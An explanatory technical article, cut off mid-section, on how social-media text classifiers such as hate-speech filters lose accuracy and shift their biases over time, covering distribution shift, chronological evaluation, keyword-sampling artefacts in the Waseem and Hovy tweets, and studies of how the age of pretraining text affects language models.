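# Text classifiers trained on social-media posts from a fixed period: how they age and what this does to their biases

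## How such classifiers are built, and what drift and bias mean

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of classes. Platforms and researchers use classifiers to find hate speech, sort posts by topic, tell praise from complaint, or guess a writer's political leaning. Builders often start with a language model, a neural network trained to predict words in a very large body of text. They then train it further on a smaller set of posts labelled by hand.

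Both bodies of text were collected up to a certain date, or within a certain period, and do not change afterwards, while the posts that the classifier has to judge do. Temporal drift is the general name for this change. Because of it, the classifier may make more mistakes as the years pass, and it carries the associations and prejudices of the older texts into a later period. The running example will be a hate-speech filter for an invented discussion forum.

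### From language model to filter

The first training stage, pretraining, needs no labels. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the method that many later classifiers follow. A computer splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), hides some of them, and adjusts the network's parameters so that the network gives the hidden tokens a higher probability.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Masked Language Models*, illustrate this with the sentence *lunch was delicious*. Suppose the procedure picks the word *delicious*. Eight times in ten it puts a blank there, one time in ten it puts in a random word (*lunch was gasp*), and one time in ten it leaves the word alone. The last two options are there because real posts contain no blanks, and a model trained only on blanks might predict well only where it meets one. BERT's procedure picks 15% of the tokens in this way. If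 M is the set of picked tokens, the quantity that training tries to make small is

L = −(1/|M|) Σ log P(xᵢ | the altered sentence), summed over the tokens xᵢ in M.

When the actual word is *delicious*, a model that gave it a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. The loss is calculated the same way whether the text expresses a fact or a prejudice. If a nationality often appears next to the word *criminal* in the books and web pages of some period, the model lowers its loss by giving *criminal* a higher probability next to that nationality.

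The second stage, fine-tuning, turns the language model into a filter. The model condenses each post into a list of numbers (768 in the smaller BERT), and the builder adds one new layer that converts this list into a probability for each class. With two classes, hateful and not hateful, the new layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, compared with about 110 million parameters from pretraining. Training on the labelled posts then adjusts both the new weights and the pretrained parameters. Devlin and colleagues put fine-tuning at an hour or less on one of Google's specialised processors for any result in their paper. Pretraining takes much more computation, so people tend to download an existing language model rather than train a new one, and the text it was pretrained on can be years older than the labelled posts.

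### Three dates

A finished filter therefore has three dates: when its pretraining text ends, when its labelled posts were written, and when it is used. Suppose the forum's operator starts from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. *RoBERTa* (2019) lists over 160 gigabytes of pretraining text, including 63 million English news articles crawled between September 2016 and February 2019. The operator has people label forum posts from 2021 and starts using the filter in January 2023.

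```
2016    2017    2018    2019    2020    2021    2022    2023    2024    2025
|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------|-------
<========================]  pretraining text (news to February 2019)
                labelled posts (2021)   [======]
                     filter in use (from January 2023)  [======================>
```

A post from March 2024 was written five years after the newest of that pretraining news and more than two years after the newest label. A word coined in 2020 may appear a few times in the labelled posts, but one coined in 2022 does not appear anywhere in the filter's training data.

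Researchers often reduce these dates to one number. In *Building for Tomorrow*, Alkhalifa, Kochkina and Zubiaga (2022) define the temporal gap as G = j − i, where i is the year of the training labels and j is the year of the test posts. For the forum's filter in 2024, G is 3. The formula omits the pretraining date, so two filters with the same G can use language models pretrained several years apart.

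### Three kinds of shift

If x is a post and y is its correct label, then P(x) describes how often each post occurs, P(y) is the share of posts with each label, and P(y|x) is the probability that a given label is correct for a given post.

**Vocabulary shift** is a change in P(x), such as new words, names and topics. Statisticians usually call it covariate shift or covariate drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) defines it as P(x) differing between two times, and calls it "pure" only when P(y|x) stays the same. An invented example is the post "The Larkfield lot should be driven out of town", where Larkfield is a refugee hostel that opened in 2023. Such a post would also have been hateful under the forum's rules in 2021, and only the name is new. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) describes a real case from 2020, when a doctored video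 that purported to show an Al Jazeera journalist in a jacuzzi set off a wave of hateful messages about jacuzzis, which nobody had associated with abuse before.

The standard statistical remedy gives extra weight to old training examples that resemble the new posts. This requires every kind of new example to have had some chance of occurring in the old data, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, and social media posts often don't meet that condition. For example, reweighting posts from 2021 can't make up for the absence of any about Larkfield.

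**Label shift** is a change in how common each class is, P(y), while the posts within each class look the same as before, so P(x|y) stays fixed. For example, hateful posts on a forum might fall from 100 per 1,000 in 2021 to 20 per 1,000 in 2024 because the operator banned the worst offenders.

**Concept shift** is a change in the correct label for the same text. "Nobody over seventy should be allowed to vote" is permissible under forum rules that cover only race and religion, but counts as hateful once the operator adds age. Changes in meanings and norms can also change the correct label, even if the rules stay the same. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, gives the example of slurs reclaimed by their targets, such as *queer*, which even human annotators struggle to label if they do not know who is speaking.

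Label shift also changes P(y|x), as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes in its overview of shifts. Suppose an ambiguous phrase occurs in 2% of hateful posts and 0.1% of harmless ones. Among 10,000 posts from 2021, 20 hateful posts and 9 harmless ones would contain the phrase, so a post containing it would be hateful with probability 69%. At the 2024 share of hateful posts, the counts would be 4 and about 10, and the probability would be 29%, even though the phrase's meaning has not changed. A change in P(y|x) is therefore not enough to diagnose concept shift, which requires a change in meanings, norms or rules that also changes P(x|y).

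Concept shift is also the hardest of these changes to notice. In the textbook chapter's extreme case, the inputs stay the same while every label flips, so the change can't be detected from the inputs alone. An operator can spot the name Larkfield in unlabelled posts, but needs fresh labels to find out that a judgement has changed.

Changes in real words seldom fall into just one category. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) discuss *gammon*, a word for ham that became a British political insult. Its meaning, usual topic and emotional charge all changed together. The researchers do not try to separate these shifts because, they say, such shifts are notoriously difficult to disentangle.

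These changes happen faster on social media than in book reviews. Reviewers keep discussing plot, characters and prose, and the words they use for a dull book last for decades. The topics of posts change with elections, disasters and new videos, and people who want to get past a filter have a reason to invent new spellings. Alkhalifa and colleagues describe this as a contrast between a closed domain and an open one, and their measurements support it.

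### Random and chronological splits

Builders estimate how well a classifier works by testing it on labelled posts held back from training. A random split ignores dates, so training and test posts come from the same period. A chronological split trains on earlier posts and tests on later ones, which is closer to actual use.

*It's about Time* (Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras, 2023) describes two ways to split rumour-detection data chronologically. The standard split sorts all posts by date, trains on the oldest 70%, uses the next 10% for tuning, and tests on the newest 20%. The stratified split sorts each class separately, cuts each list at the same percentages, and merges the corresponding pieces. Mu et al. needed the stratified split because the rumours and non-rumours in two of their four collections came from different periods. However, it cannot be used to detect label shift, because every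 piece contains the same share of each class.

A more mundane problem with random splits is that nearly identical posts can end up in both the training and test sets, so the classifier only has to recognise a near copy. Mu and colleagues show two tweets about the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker, identical except that one has "that" where the other has "who".

Comparing the two splits directly is a little unfair because they test on different posts. *No Time Like the Present* (2022), a study of comment moderation, avoids this by using one test set and two training sets of equal size. One training set comes from an earlier period and the other from the same period as the test comments, and neither includes any test comments. A difference in score then reflects when the training comments were written.

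Neither kind of split accounts for the first of the three dates, that of the language model. If the labelled posts are from 2015 and the language model is from 2018, even the latest test posts are older than the model. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this leak in their own experiments. A chronological test on old data can therefore overstate how well a filter will work in real use, where the posts are newer than all of its training data.

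### Counting errors

Suppose the forum's operator has people check 1,000 posts from 2021 that the filter did not train on.

| | Human label: hateful | Human label: not hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags the post | 80 | 45 |
| Filter lets it through | 20 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the filter caught, 80 / (80 + 20) = 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 71 on a scale of 0 to 100. It is closer to the lower of the two, so a filter cannot get a high F1 by flagging everything. Many studies report macro F1, which computes F1 for each class separately and takes the plain average. The harmless class here has an F1 of 96, so the macro F1 is 84, well above the 71 for the hateful class alone.

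The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the filter flags, here 45 / 900 = 5%. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, is 93.5%, but a filter that never flags anything would score 90%. For this reason, *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, advises against using accuracy whenever one class is rare.

All these figures depend on a threshold. The filter outputs a probability, and the operator decides how high it must be for the filter to flag a post. A lower threshold catches more hate but also flags more harmless posts. Google's machine-learning course recommends choosing the threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is. AUC does not depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. It equals the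 chance that a random hateful post gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table above gives one point on that curve, at a 5% false positive rate and 80% recall. If straight lines join that point to the curve's two end corners, the area under them is 0.875.

Label shift affects some of these measures much more than others. In the 2024 forum, 20 posts per thousand are hateful. If recall stays at 80% and the false positive rate at 5%, the filter now catches 16 of them and wrongly flags 49 harmless posts. Precision falls from 64% to 25% and F1 from 71 to 38, while AUC does not change. The filter still separates hateful posts from harmless ones as well as before, so a fall in F1 is hard to interpret unless the class shares are also reported.

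### Three things that papers call bias

The word "bias" causes much confusion in this literature. Di Bonaventura and colleagues use "temporal bias" for the decline in a classifier's performance over time. Jin and colleagues define it as the change in topics, language and norms, and treat social bias separately. "Accuracy loss over time" is a plainer name for the decline and does not imply prejudice.

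Social bias is a systematic association inside the model between a group of people and a trait, sentiment or label. Researchers can look for it by giving the language model a sentence such as "The people from that town are ___" and counting hostile completions for different towns. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often the finished classifier mislabels posts by or about them. False positives matter a lot because a filter that keeps flagging harmless posts about a group can drive the group out of the conversation.

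Any of the three can change without the others. For example, the forum might have members from two towns, A and B, who at first write the same number of posts, and the filter might misjudge 5% of A's posts and 10% of B's.

| Situation | Overall error | Hostile completions, B minus A | Error gap, B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 7.5% | 10 points | 5 points |
| B's share of posts grows from 50% to 80% | 9% | 10 points | 5 points |
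| Instead, errors on A's posts fall to 3% and on B's rise to 12% | 7.5% | 10 points | 9 points |
| Instead, the operator swaps in a newer language model and the filter's decisions stay the same | 7.5% | 14 points | 5 points |

The first change is what *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) calls demographic shift, a change in who is writing. The filter makes more mistakes overall even though it treats each town exactly as it did at launch. The third column, unlike those beside it, cannot change unless someone alters the model's parameters, because it is based on the model's answers to a fixed set of test sentences. Accuracy and the error gap can both get worse even in a filter that nobody has changed since 2023.

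## Checking what the labelled posts were about

A filter's labelled posts are easier to inspect than its language model, because there are only thousands of them and anyone can read them. The main check is how their topics relate to their labels. People often choose these posts by searching for particular words over a few weeks, so the filter may learn to treat whatever was being argued about then as a sign of hate.

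### Why builders search by keyword

Abusive posts are so rare that labelling a random sample wastes most of the effort. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive. At the lower figure, finding 1,000 abusive tweets would require labelling about a million.

Boosted random sampling gets round this by adding posts that are likely to be abusive, such as those from users whom moderators have blocked, to a random sample. Topic-biased sampling, as *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) calls it, starts from a list of keywords or from subjects known to attract abuse. It is quick, but it changes what the set contains. *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compares three collections and reports that the more a collection depended on keywords, the fewer abusive posts it had relative to merely offensive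 ones.

Collecting posts by keyword also ties the labels to a period. Suppose the forum's operator gathered the 2021 posts partly by searching for "Dunmore", the name of a mayor involved in a bitter row that autumn. Most posts that mention Dunmore would be hateful, and the filter would learn to treat the name as evidence of hate. By 2024 the row is over and people mention Dunmore when they complain about parking. The filter flags some of those complaints, and it misses attacks on the Larkfield hostel, which no labelled post mentions.

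### The cooking-show tweets

The best-documented real case is a set of 16,914 English tweets that Waseem and Hovy labelled for *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* (2016). They first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms about minorities, and noted which words recurred in the hateful results. One was #MKR, the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian TV cooking contest whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They then spent two months collecting tweets with 17 search terms, including "MKR", "feminazi", "gamergate", "islam terrorism" and "asian drive". They labelled 3,383 tweets sexist, 1,972 racist and the rest neither.

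Waseem and Hovy themselves noticed that viewers of the show had written many of the sexist tweets, which they called a "sampling effect". The show's hashtag was the third most common word in the sexist tweets, ahead of "women". Their classifier worked on short strings of letters, and two of the strings that counted most towards labelling a tweet sexist were "ka" and "kat", presumably because one contestant was called Kat.

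Some of the labels are also debatable. Waseem and Hovy considered the tweet "There just horrible #lemontarts #MKR" sexist and preferred that label for many similar tweets, but an outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, did not think this one was sexist. A classifier trained on the set therefore has to learn that dislike of a contestant on this show often counts as sexism, which is hard to work out from the words alone.

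Wiegand and colleagues found that the four words most strongly associated with the abusive label in the Waseem and Hovy set were topic words rather than abusive ones: *commentator*, *comedian*, *football* and *announcer*. Many of the sexist tweets were about women commentating on sport. In a comparison set that Founta and colleagues had built by boosted random sampling, the top ten words were all swear words, slurs and insults. Wiegand and colleagues then trained a classifier on the Waseem and Hovy tweets and ran it on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, although at most 5% were. None of the 17 search terms is about sport, so a builder who checked only those terms would have missed this problem.

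Deleting 25 such topic words lowered the classifier's F1 from 80.5 to 74.7, and deleting the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3. Each list was a tiny part of the vocabulary. Some of the original score evidently came from words that have nothing to do with abuse.

Authorship was a second problem, because two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one account had written 99% of the racist ones. A classifier can score well on such data by recognising one person's style or favourite subjects.

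### Five data sets, split by date

Wiegand and colleagues ignored dates when they divided the tweets. Jin and colleagues compared random and chronological splits on the same tweets and on four other datasets whose posts could be dated. They merged the labels into abusive and non-abusive, trained on 70% of the posts, tuned on 15%, tested on 15%, and averaged the results of five runs. Their chronological split was stratified to keep the proportion of abusive posts the same in each part, so label shift cannot explain the losses.

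The table gives macro F1 on the random test posts and then on the latest ones. The word-count model is a logistic regression whose only input is which words a post contains. The language model is RoBERTa for English and a BERT model specific to each of the other languages.

| Posts | Period | How the makers found them | Word-count model | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English tweets (Waseem and Hovy) | April 2013 to January 2016 | Slurs, hashtags and topical terms | 79.2 → 63.2 | 83.3 → 66.3 |
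| English tweets (Founta) | 10 days in March and April 2017 | Boosted random sample | 84.2 → 85.4 | 88.5 → 88.0 |
| Chinese comments on Weibo | April 2012 to June 2020 | Replies to posts found by gender-related keywords | 73.0 → 68.5 | 77.5 → 76.8 |
| Spanish tweets | February to December 2017 | Random collection, filtered with lists of hate terms and insults | 70.6 → 71.8 | 73.4 → 72.7 |
| Italian tweets | February 2015 to April 2017 | Neutral keywords about immigrants, Roma and Muslims | 75.4 → 71.7 | 74.9 → 65.1 |

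RoBERTa lost 17 points on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, while the language models lost less than one point on three of the other sets. Jin and colleagues conclude that longer periods generally bring larger losses. The Founta set fits that pattern, but it covers only ten days, so it provides almost no evidence about ageing. Its main topics included WrestleMania 33, a chemical attack in Syria and pineapple on pizza. A filter trained on those tweets might do badly a year later, but testing it on tweets from the same ten days could not reveal that.

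Jin and colleagues also tried a version of RoBERTa that had already been trained on 11 English sets of hateful and toxic text. It did better on the Waseem and Hovy tweets, where its score fell from 87.6 to 74.7. Nearly all of the drop came from missed abuse. Recall on abusive tweets fell from 84.0 to 40.2, while precision on them rose from 82.6 to 88.0, so the classifier flagged far fewer tweets but was usually right about those. The published figures are slightly inconsistent, because the recalls of the two classes average 68.8 but the overall recall is given as 72.2. If the overall figure is correct, recall on abusive tweets was nearer 47, which is still below half.

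They take the smaller loss as a sign that prior training on hate speech helps a classifier last. They may be right, but they do not name the 11 sets. If the Waseem and Hovy tweets were among them, the model had already seen some of its test posts with their labels.

The cause was that the cooking show hardly appears in tweets from before March 2015, when the test period began. In the training tweets, the words most correlated with abuse were *sexist* (0.16), *women* (0.12) and *islam* (0.09). In the later tweets they were *kat* (0.55), *#mkr* (0.46) and *andre* (0.23). Andre was another contestant. The model missed tweets that called Kat a horrible person or wished the pair would leave the show. It was more likely to catch abuse of the contestants when the tweet also contained a gendered word such as "girls".

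Some of these misses look like the tweets that the outside reviewer had declined to call sexist. The measured loss therefore comes partly from names that were new to the classifier and partly from labels that a reasonable person might not have given. It could also come from a change in writers as well as topics, if the most prolific accounts were active at different times. Jin and colleagues did not test for this.

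### Why the Chinese comments held up

The Weibo comments cover the longest period of the five data sets, yet BERT lost only 0.7 points on them. Jin and colleagues think the search terms are the likely reason. The terms for the Weibo set were general words such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", whereas "MKR" is the name of one programme. They also consider the language and the task, which is narrower because the labels cover only sexism, but say they have too few data sets to settle whether language or culture matters.

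The contrast is less sharp given how the dataset was collected. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *SWSR*, chose seven keywords related to "hot topics and events", including the MeToo movement, which supplied 1,340 of the 9,087 posts they first collected. The texts they labelled were replies to such posts, and a reply need not contain any keyword. This could have protected the set as much as the choice of keywords did. They also state that they collected only posts from June 2015 to June 2020. A reply cannot be older than the post it answers, so the labelled replies may span five years rather than eight.

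The Italian tweets are a bigger problem for the explanation, because they were also collected with neutral keywords and BERT still lost 9.7 points in a little over two years. Its recall on hateful tweets fell from 50.4 to 31.4. General search terms therefore don't guarantee that a dataset will stay useful. A narrow task doesn't either, since the cooking-show tweets that caused so much trouble were about sexism.

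The Chinese comments also changed over time, and the word-count model lost 4.5 points on them. Jin and colleagues measured the overlap between training and test vocabulary with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that occur in both parts divided by the number that occur in either. Moving from a random to a chronological split lowered it by 0.032 for the Chinese comments and by 0.017 for the Italian tweets. The Chinese vocabulary therefore changed more, but BERT lost far less on the Chinese comments. The number of new words seems to matter less than whether the label depends on them. BERT may have already learned related words for women, men and marriage in pretraining, whereas RoBERTa could not have learned from pretraining how the annotators would label complaints about Kat and Andre.

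It is still sensible to avoid event names when searching for posts to label. But the evidence comes from comparing a few datasets that also differ in language, platform, size and labelling rules, so nobody can say how many points of performance this preserves.

### Removing the topic words

If event names cause the problem, one remedy is to delete them. Jin and colleagues tried this on the Waseem and Hovy tweets with the hate-adapted model. They made one list of words with a topic-modelling program, which groups words that tend to occur together. For another, they took the words the model gave most attention to in each abusive tweet and picked out by hand those tied to a topic.

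| Words deleted | F1, random split | F1, later tweets | Drop | Accuracy, later tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.6 | 74.7 | 12.9 | 81.6% |
| Topic-model list | 84.8 | 73.2 | 11.5 | 80.5% |
| Attention list | 85.0 | 75.0 | 9.9 | 81.5% |
| Both lists | 81.8 | 72.1 | 9.7 | 79.4% |

Jin and colleagues conclude that filtering reduces the problem. The drop in score from the random split to later tweets does shrink in every row, but because the score on the random split falls. The score on later tweets, which is what an operator cares about, rises by 0.3 points with the attention list and falls with the other two. Deleting both lists gives the smallest drop but also the worst classifier.

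The experiment also relied on hindsight. Most of the words on the attention list were names and hashtags from the cooking show, a topic from the test period, so someone building a classifier in 2014 could not have known to delete them.

### A model that never saw the labels

Jin and colleagues had OpenAssistant, a chat model with 30 billion parameters, classify the same test tweets as abusive or not, without training it on the labelled tweets. They expected its scores on the random and later test sets to be the same. On the Founta tweets they were nearly the same (70.5 and 70.8), but on the Waseem and Hovy tweets the model scored 64.3 on the random test set and 71.5 on the later one.

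They suggest that the later abuse was more explicit, and found a swear word in 8.4% of the later test tweets against 5.6% of the random ones. In a test set of 2,536 tweets, that is about 71 more tweets with swearing, but the rise in accuracy from 64.5% to 72.4% is about 200 more correct decisions. Swearing can therefore explain only part of the rise, and the later tweets must have been easier for this model in some other way too.

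The result still shows that the two test sets differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the age of the training labels, and that the later tweets are not harder for every model. OpenAssistant beat the ordinary RoBERTa on the later tweets, 71.5 to 66.3, though the hate-adapted RoBERTa beat both.

### Identity words as false cues

Names of groups can mislead a classifier just as names of contestants can, and they stay in use much longer. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word *gay* appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of comments were toxic, as in their test set, then roughly 58% of the comments containing the word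 were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005), and the classifier had learnt to associate the word with toxicity.

Dixon and colleagues added text instead of deleting words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected identity words harmlessly, and matched them by length because toxic comments tend to be short. To measure the effect, they put 51 identity words into the same set of sentence templates and added up how far each word's false positive rate was from the overall rate. The added text reduced this total by 29%, while the same number of random passages increased it slightly. AUC on ordinary comments fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. Deleting topic words reduced performance much more in Jin and colleagues' experiment, although the two tasks are not directly comparable.

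Topics, like single words, can be false cues. Davidson and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling*, studied the Founta tweets, the dataset on which scores barely fell over ten days. Most topics had no link with African-American English, but a few were both unusually common in that dialect and unusually likely to be labelled abusive. A steady score over time is therefore not evidence that the labels are free of such associations.

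Recent large language models seem less prone to flagging a sentence merely because it mentions a group. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, gave four of them 421 test sentences, each in seven versions that differed only in the group named. GLM-5.3-Flash had at first seemed to over-flag harmless sentences about Black people, flagging 10.4% of them against at most 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 mistakes there involved reclaimed slurs, which the test suite includes only for some groups. When only the group named differed, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points.

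Hy4 Preview failed to flag hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups. For DeepSeek Flash, the difference was 4.4 points. Hy4 classed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. Adding a definition of hate speech that lists sex did not remove the difference. The sentences are artificial and all four models come from Chinese companies, so the figures may not apply to other systems. But Waseem and Hovy had disagreed with their reviewer ten years earlier over the same question of when dislike of a woman counts as sexism.

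### How to inspect a set

The forum's operator can begin by dating every post and plotting the number of hateful and harmless posts per month. If most of the hateful posts come from one month, that month deserves a closer look. Some old collections contain only tweet identifiers and labels. The identifiers run in time order, so the tweets can still be sorted, but their text may no longer be available. Antypas and Camacho-Collados (2023) tried to download three such collections, including the Waseem and Hovy tweets, for *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* and could not retrieve about 10,000 tweets.

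The next thing to check is the search terms, which are usually in the paper or the collection script. If they are lost, a topic model can help reconstruct what the dataset's makers were looking for. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) recommends topic modelling, then having a person judge each topic. If the terms are known, *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes two ways to measure their influence: how similar each topic's words are to the search terms on average, and how likely a topic is to contain a search term.

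The operator then lists the words that go most strongly with each label. Wiegand and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, which for a word w and the hateful class is

PMI = log₂ [ P(hateful | w) / P(hateful) ].

Suppose 10% of the forum's 10,000 labelled posts are hateful, and that Dunmore appears in 200 posts, 150 of them hateful. The PMI is log₂(0.75 / 0.10) = 2.9. A misspelling that occurs once, in a hateful post, gets 3.3, so it is best to ignore words with fewer than, say, 20 posts. Doing the calculation separately for each period shows which words belong to an event:

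| Period in 2021 | Posts with "Dunmore" | Hateful | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to August | 20 | 2 | 0 |
| September to December | 180 | 148 | 3.0 |

We assume the base rate is 10% in both periods. A slur would score high in both, but the mayor's name had no connection with hate until the row began. Counting each author's posts as part of the same check will show whether one or two people wrote most of the posts in a class.

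The remedy depends on the kind of error. For false alarms, adding harmless posts that contain the suspect word looks better than deleting the word, given the drawbacks each showed in the experiments above. Wiegand and colleagues recommend randomly sampling extra posts for each such word and limiting the number of posts per author, though they tested neither. Deleting words or adding harmless posts can't give the filter information about a new subject such as Larkfield. If the filter is missing abuse on new subjects, the operator has to collect new posts, preferably from many topics.

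Antypas and Camacho-Collados offer some evidence for that preference. They trained four language models on a mixture of a dozen hate-speech sets, and on single sets of the same size. On 200 tweets from 2022 that belonged to none of the sets, the models trained on the mixture scored between 10 and 25 F1 points higher than those trained on the single set that had done best overall. The test was small and covered only tweets connected with two awareness days, one for women and one for sexual and gender minorities.

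Before paying for new labels, the operator can repeat the football test by having someone read a few hundred recent posts that mention Dunmore and counting how many the filter flags.

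## Checking what the pretraining text taught the language model

Nobody can read 160 gigabytes of pretraining text, and many developers never release theirs. But the operator can test the language model directly, before it is trained on any labels, by hiding words in posts with known dates and checking what it predicts in their place. These predictions depend on when people wrote its pretraining text.

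### One model per quarter

In *TimeLMs*, Loureiro, Barbieri and colleagues (2022) trained a series of language models that differ mainly in how recent their training tweets are. They wanted ordinary conversation rather than posts on chosen subjects, so they searched Twitter for the ten most common English words and took a set number of tweets every five minutes. They skipped retweets, quotes, adverts and tweets with links or pictures. Then they deleted everything by the most active 1% of users, assuming that many were bots. They also removed near-identical tweets and replaced the names of unverified users with a placeholder.

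The base model is RoBERTa, further pretrained on 90 million tweets up to the end of 2019, which took about 15 days on eight graphics processors. Every three months the researchers continued pretraining the latest model on 4.2 million tweets from the new quarter. By the end of 2021 they had eight quarterly models, the last of which had been trained on 124 million tweets in total. They also set aside 300,000 other tweets from each quarter for testing.

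Their measure is pseudo-perplexity, which shows how poorly a masked model predicts a text. The program hides one token at a time, notes the probability that the model gives to the real token, and repeats this for all N tokens:

PPPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(xᵢ | all the other tokens) ).

Suppose a model gives the three words of *lunch was delicious* probabilities of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1. Their geometric mean is about 0.25, and the pseudo-perplexity is its inverse, about 4. A perfect model would score 1. The table shows some of the results.

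| Model's newest tweets | Tested on Jan–Mar 2020 | Oct–Dec 2020 | Jan–Mar 2021 | Oct–Dec 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 4.823 | 4.928 | 5.093 | 5.362 |
| Jan–Mar 2020 | 4.521 | 4.692 | 4.862 | 5.140 |
| Oct–Dec 2020 | 4.533 | 4.361 | 4.571 | 4.859 |
| Oct–Dec 2021 | 4.467 | 4.263 | 4.351 | 4.463 |
| Oct–Dec 2021, with both years added in one go | 4.319 | 4.219 | 4.322 | 4.489 |

The early-2020 model scores 4.521 on tweets from its own quarter and 5.140 on tweets from late 2021, which is 13.7% worse. The late-2021 model scores 4.463 on the same late-2021 tweets, so the early-2020 model does 15.2% worse than the newer model on them.

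The 13.7% compares one model on two sets of tweets, so it may partly reflect that the later tweets are harder for any model to predict, perhaps because they contain more names or slang. The bottom row suggests that they are. The model there trained on equal numbers of tweets from every quarter of 2020 and 2021, yet it still did 3.9% worse on the late-2021 tweets than on the early-2020 ones. Its 90 million older tweets were closer in time to early 2020, though, so difficulty may not explain all of the 3.9%. The 15.2% compares two models on the same set of tweets, so the difficulty of the tweets cancels out. It is the more useful figure for an operator, who can choose a model but not the posts. However, the newer model had also trained on 29 million more tweets.

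To separate the effect of newer tweets from the effect of more tweets, Loureiro and colleagues trained an extra model on twice as many tweets from the third quarter of 2021, which gave it the same total as the fourth-quarter model. On fourth-quarter tweets, the ordinary third-quarter model scored 4.565, the one with double data 4.534, and the fourth-quarter model 4.463 (lower is better). So about 30% of the improvement came from having more tweets and 70% from having newer ones. This is only one comparison over one quarter, but it shows that quantity doesn't explain the whole improvement.

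The researchers also gave each model sentences with a word missing. For "So glad I'm ___ vaccinated", the most likely word was *not* throughout 2020, *getting* in early 2021, and *fully* from the spring of 2021. For "Looking forward to watching ___ Game tonight!", only the last model, from after the Korean series came out, gave *Squid*.

Of the three prompts, "I keep forgetting to bring a ___" gave the oddest results. The early-2020 model's top answers were *bag*, *purse* and *charger*. The next two models put *mask* first, but by the end of 2020 it had dropped out of the top three, although people were still wearing masks. Training on a small batch of recent tweets can evidently displace a prediction learned from an earlier batch. This does not mean that the later models forgot 2020 in general, since the last model predicts tweets from spring 2020 almost as well as the model from that spring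 did (4.455 against 4.439).

### Does the age still matter after fine-tuning?

A builder might hope that fresh labels would make up for an old language model, because the filter's job is not to predict words. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested this directly. It also estimated that models pretrained before 2020 still accounted for 58% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in April 2023.

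Researchers pretrained four 1.5-billion-parameter models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned every model on each year's labels for five tasks and tested it on every year's test set. Two of the tasks used tweets, one to predict the writer's political affiliation and the other to classify the entities mentioned. Because all four models got the same labels, differences between them must come from pretraining.

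Each year between the pretraining text and the test posts lowered the score by 0.41 points on average, and each year between the labels and the test posts lowered it by 2.84. For political affiliation, the yearly losses were 0.28 and 4.93 points. If the forum's filter behaved like that task, then in 2024 its five-year-old pretraining text would lower its score by about 1.4 points and its three-year-old labels by nearly 15. These estimates are rough because they assume the same loss every year and come from a task that is unusually sensitive to old labels, but they suggest spending on new labels first.

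Pretraining text can also be too new. The 2022 models did worse than older ones on test data from the Obama years, though the loss was steeper when the posts were newer than the pretraining text. Longpre and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model of only 20 million parameters and found no clear effect of pretraining age. The effect averaged 0.08 points a year and was reversed on one task. They suspect that small models cannot use such subtle cues. The smaller versions of RoBERTa and BERT have a little over 100 million parameters, which puts them between the two sizes tested, so the effect on a typical filter could be anywhere from nothing to half a point a year.

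### Political leanings from news and Reddit

An average score can stay the same while the mistakes move from one group to another. To look for this, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and the text generator GPT-2 on each of six collections of text. Three contained left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles. The other three contained posts from left-wing, right-wing and non-political sections of Reddit, with between 800,000 and 950,000 posts each. To avoid creating hateful models, the researchers first used a hate-speech classifier to remove text that looked hateful.

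The researchers measured the models' political leanings with the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". It gives an economic score from −10 (left) to 10 (right) and a social score from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian). RoBERTa cannot hold a conversation, so they had it fill the blank in "I ___ with this statement". They added up the probabilities of words like *agree* and *support*, and separately those of words like *disagree* and *oppose*. They counted a difference of more than 0.3 between the two totals as a strong opinion.

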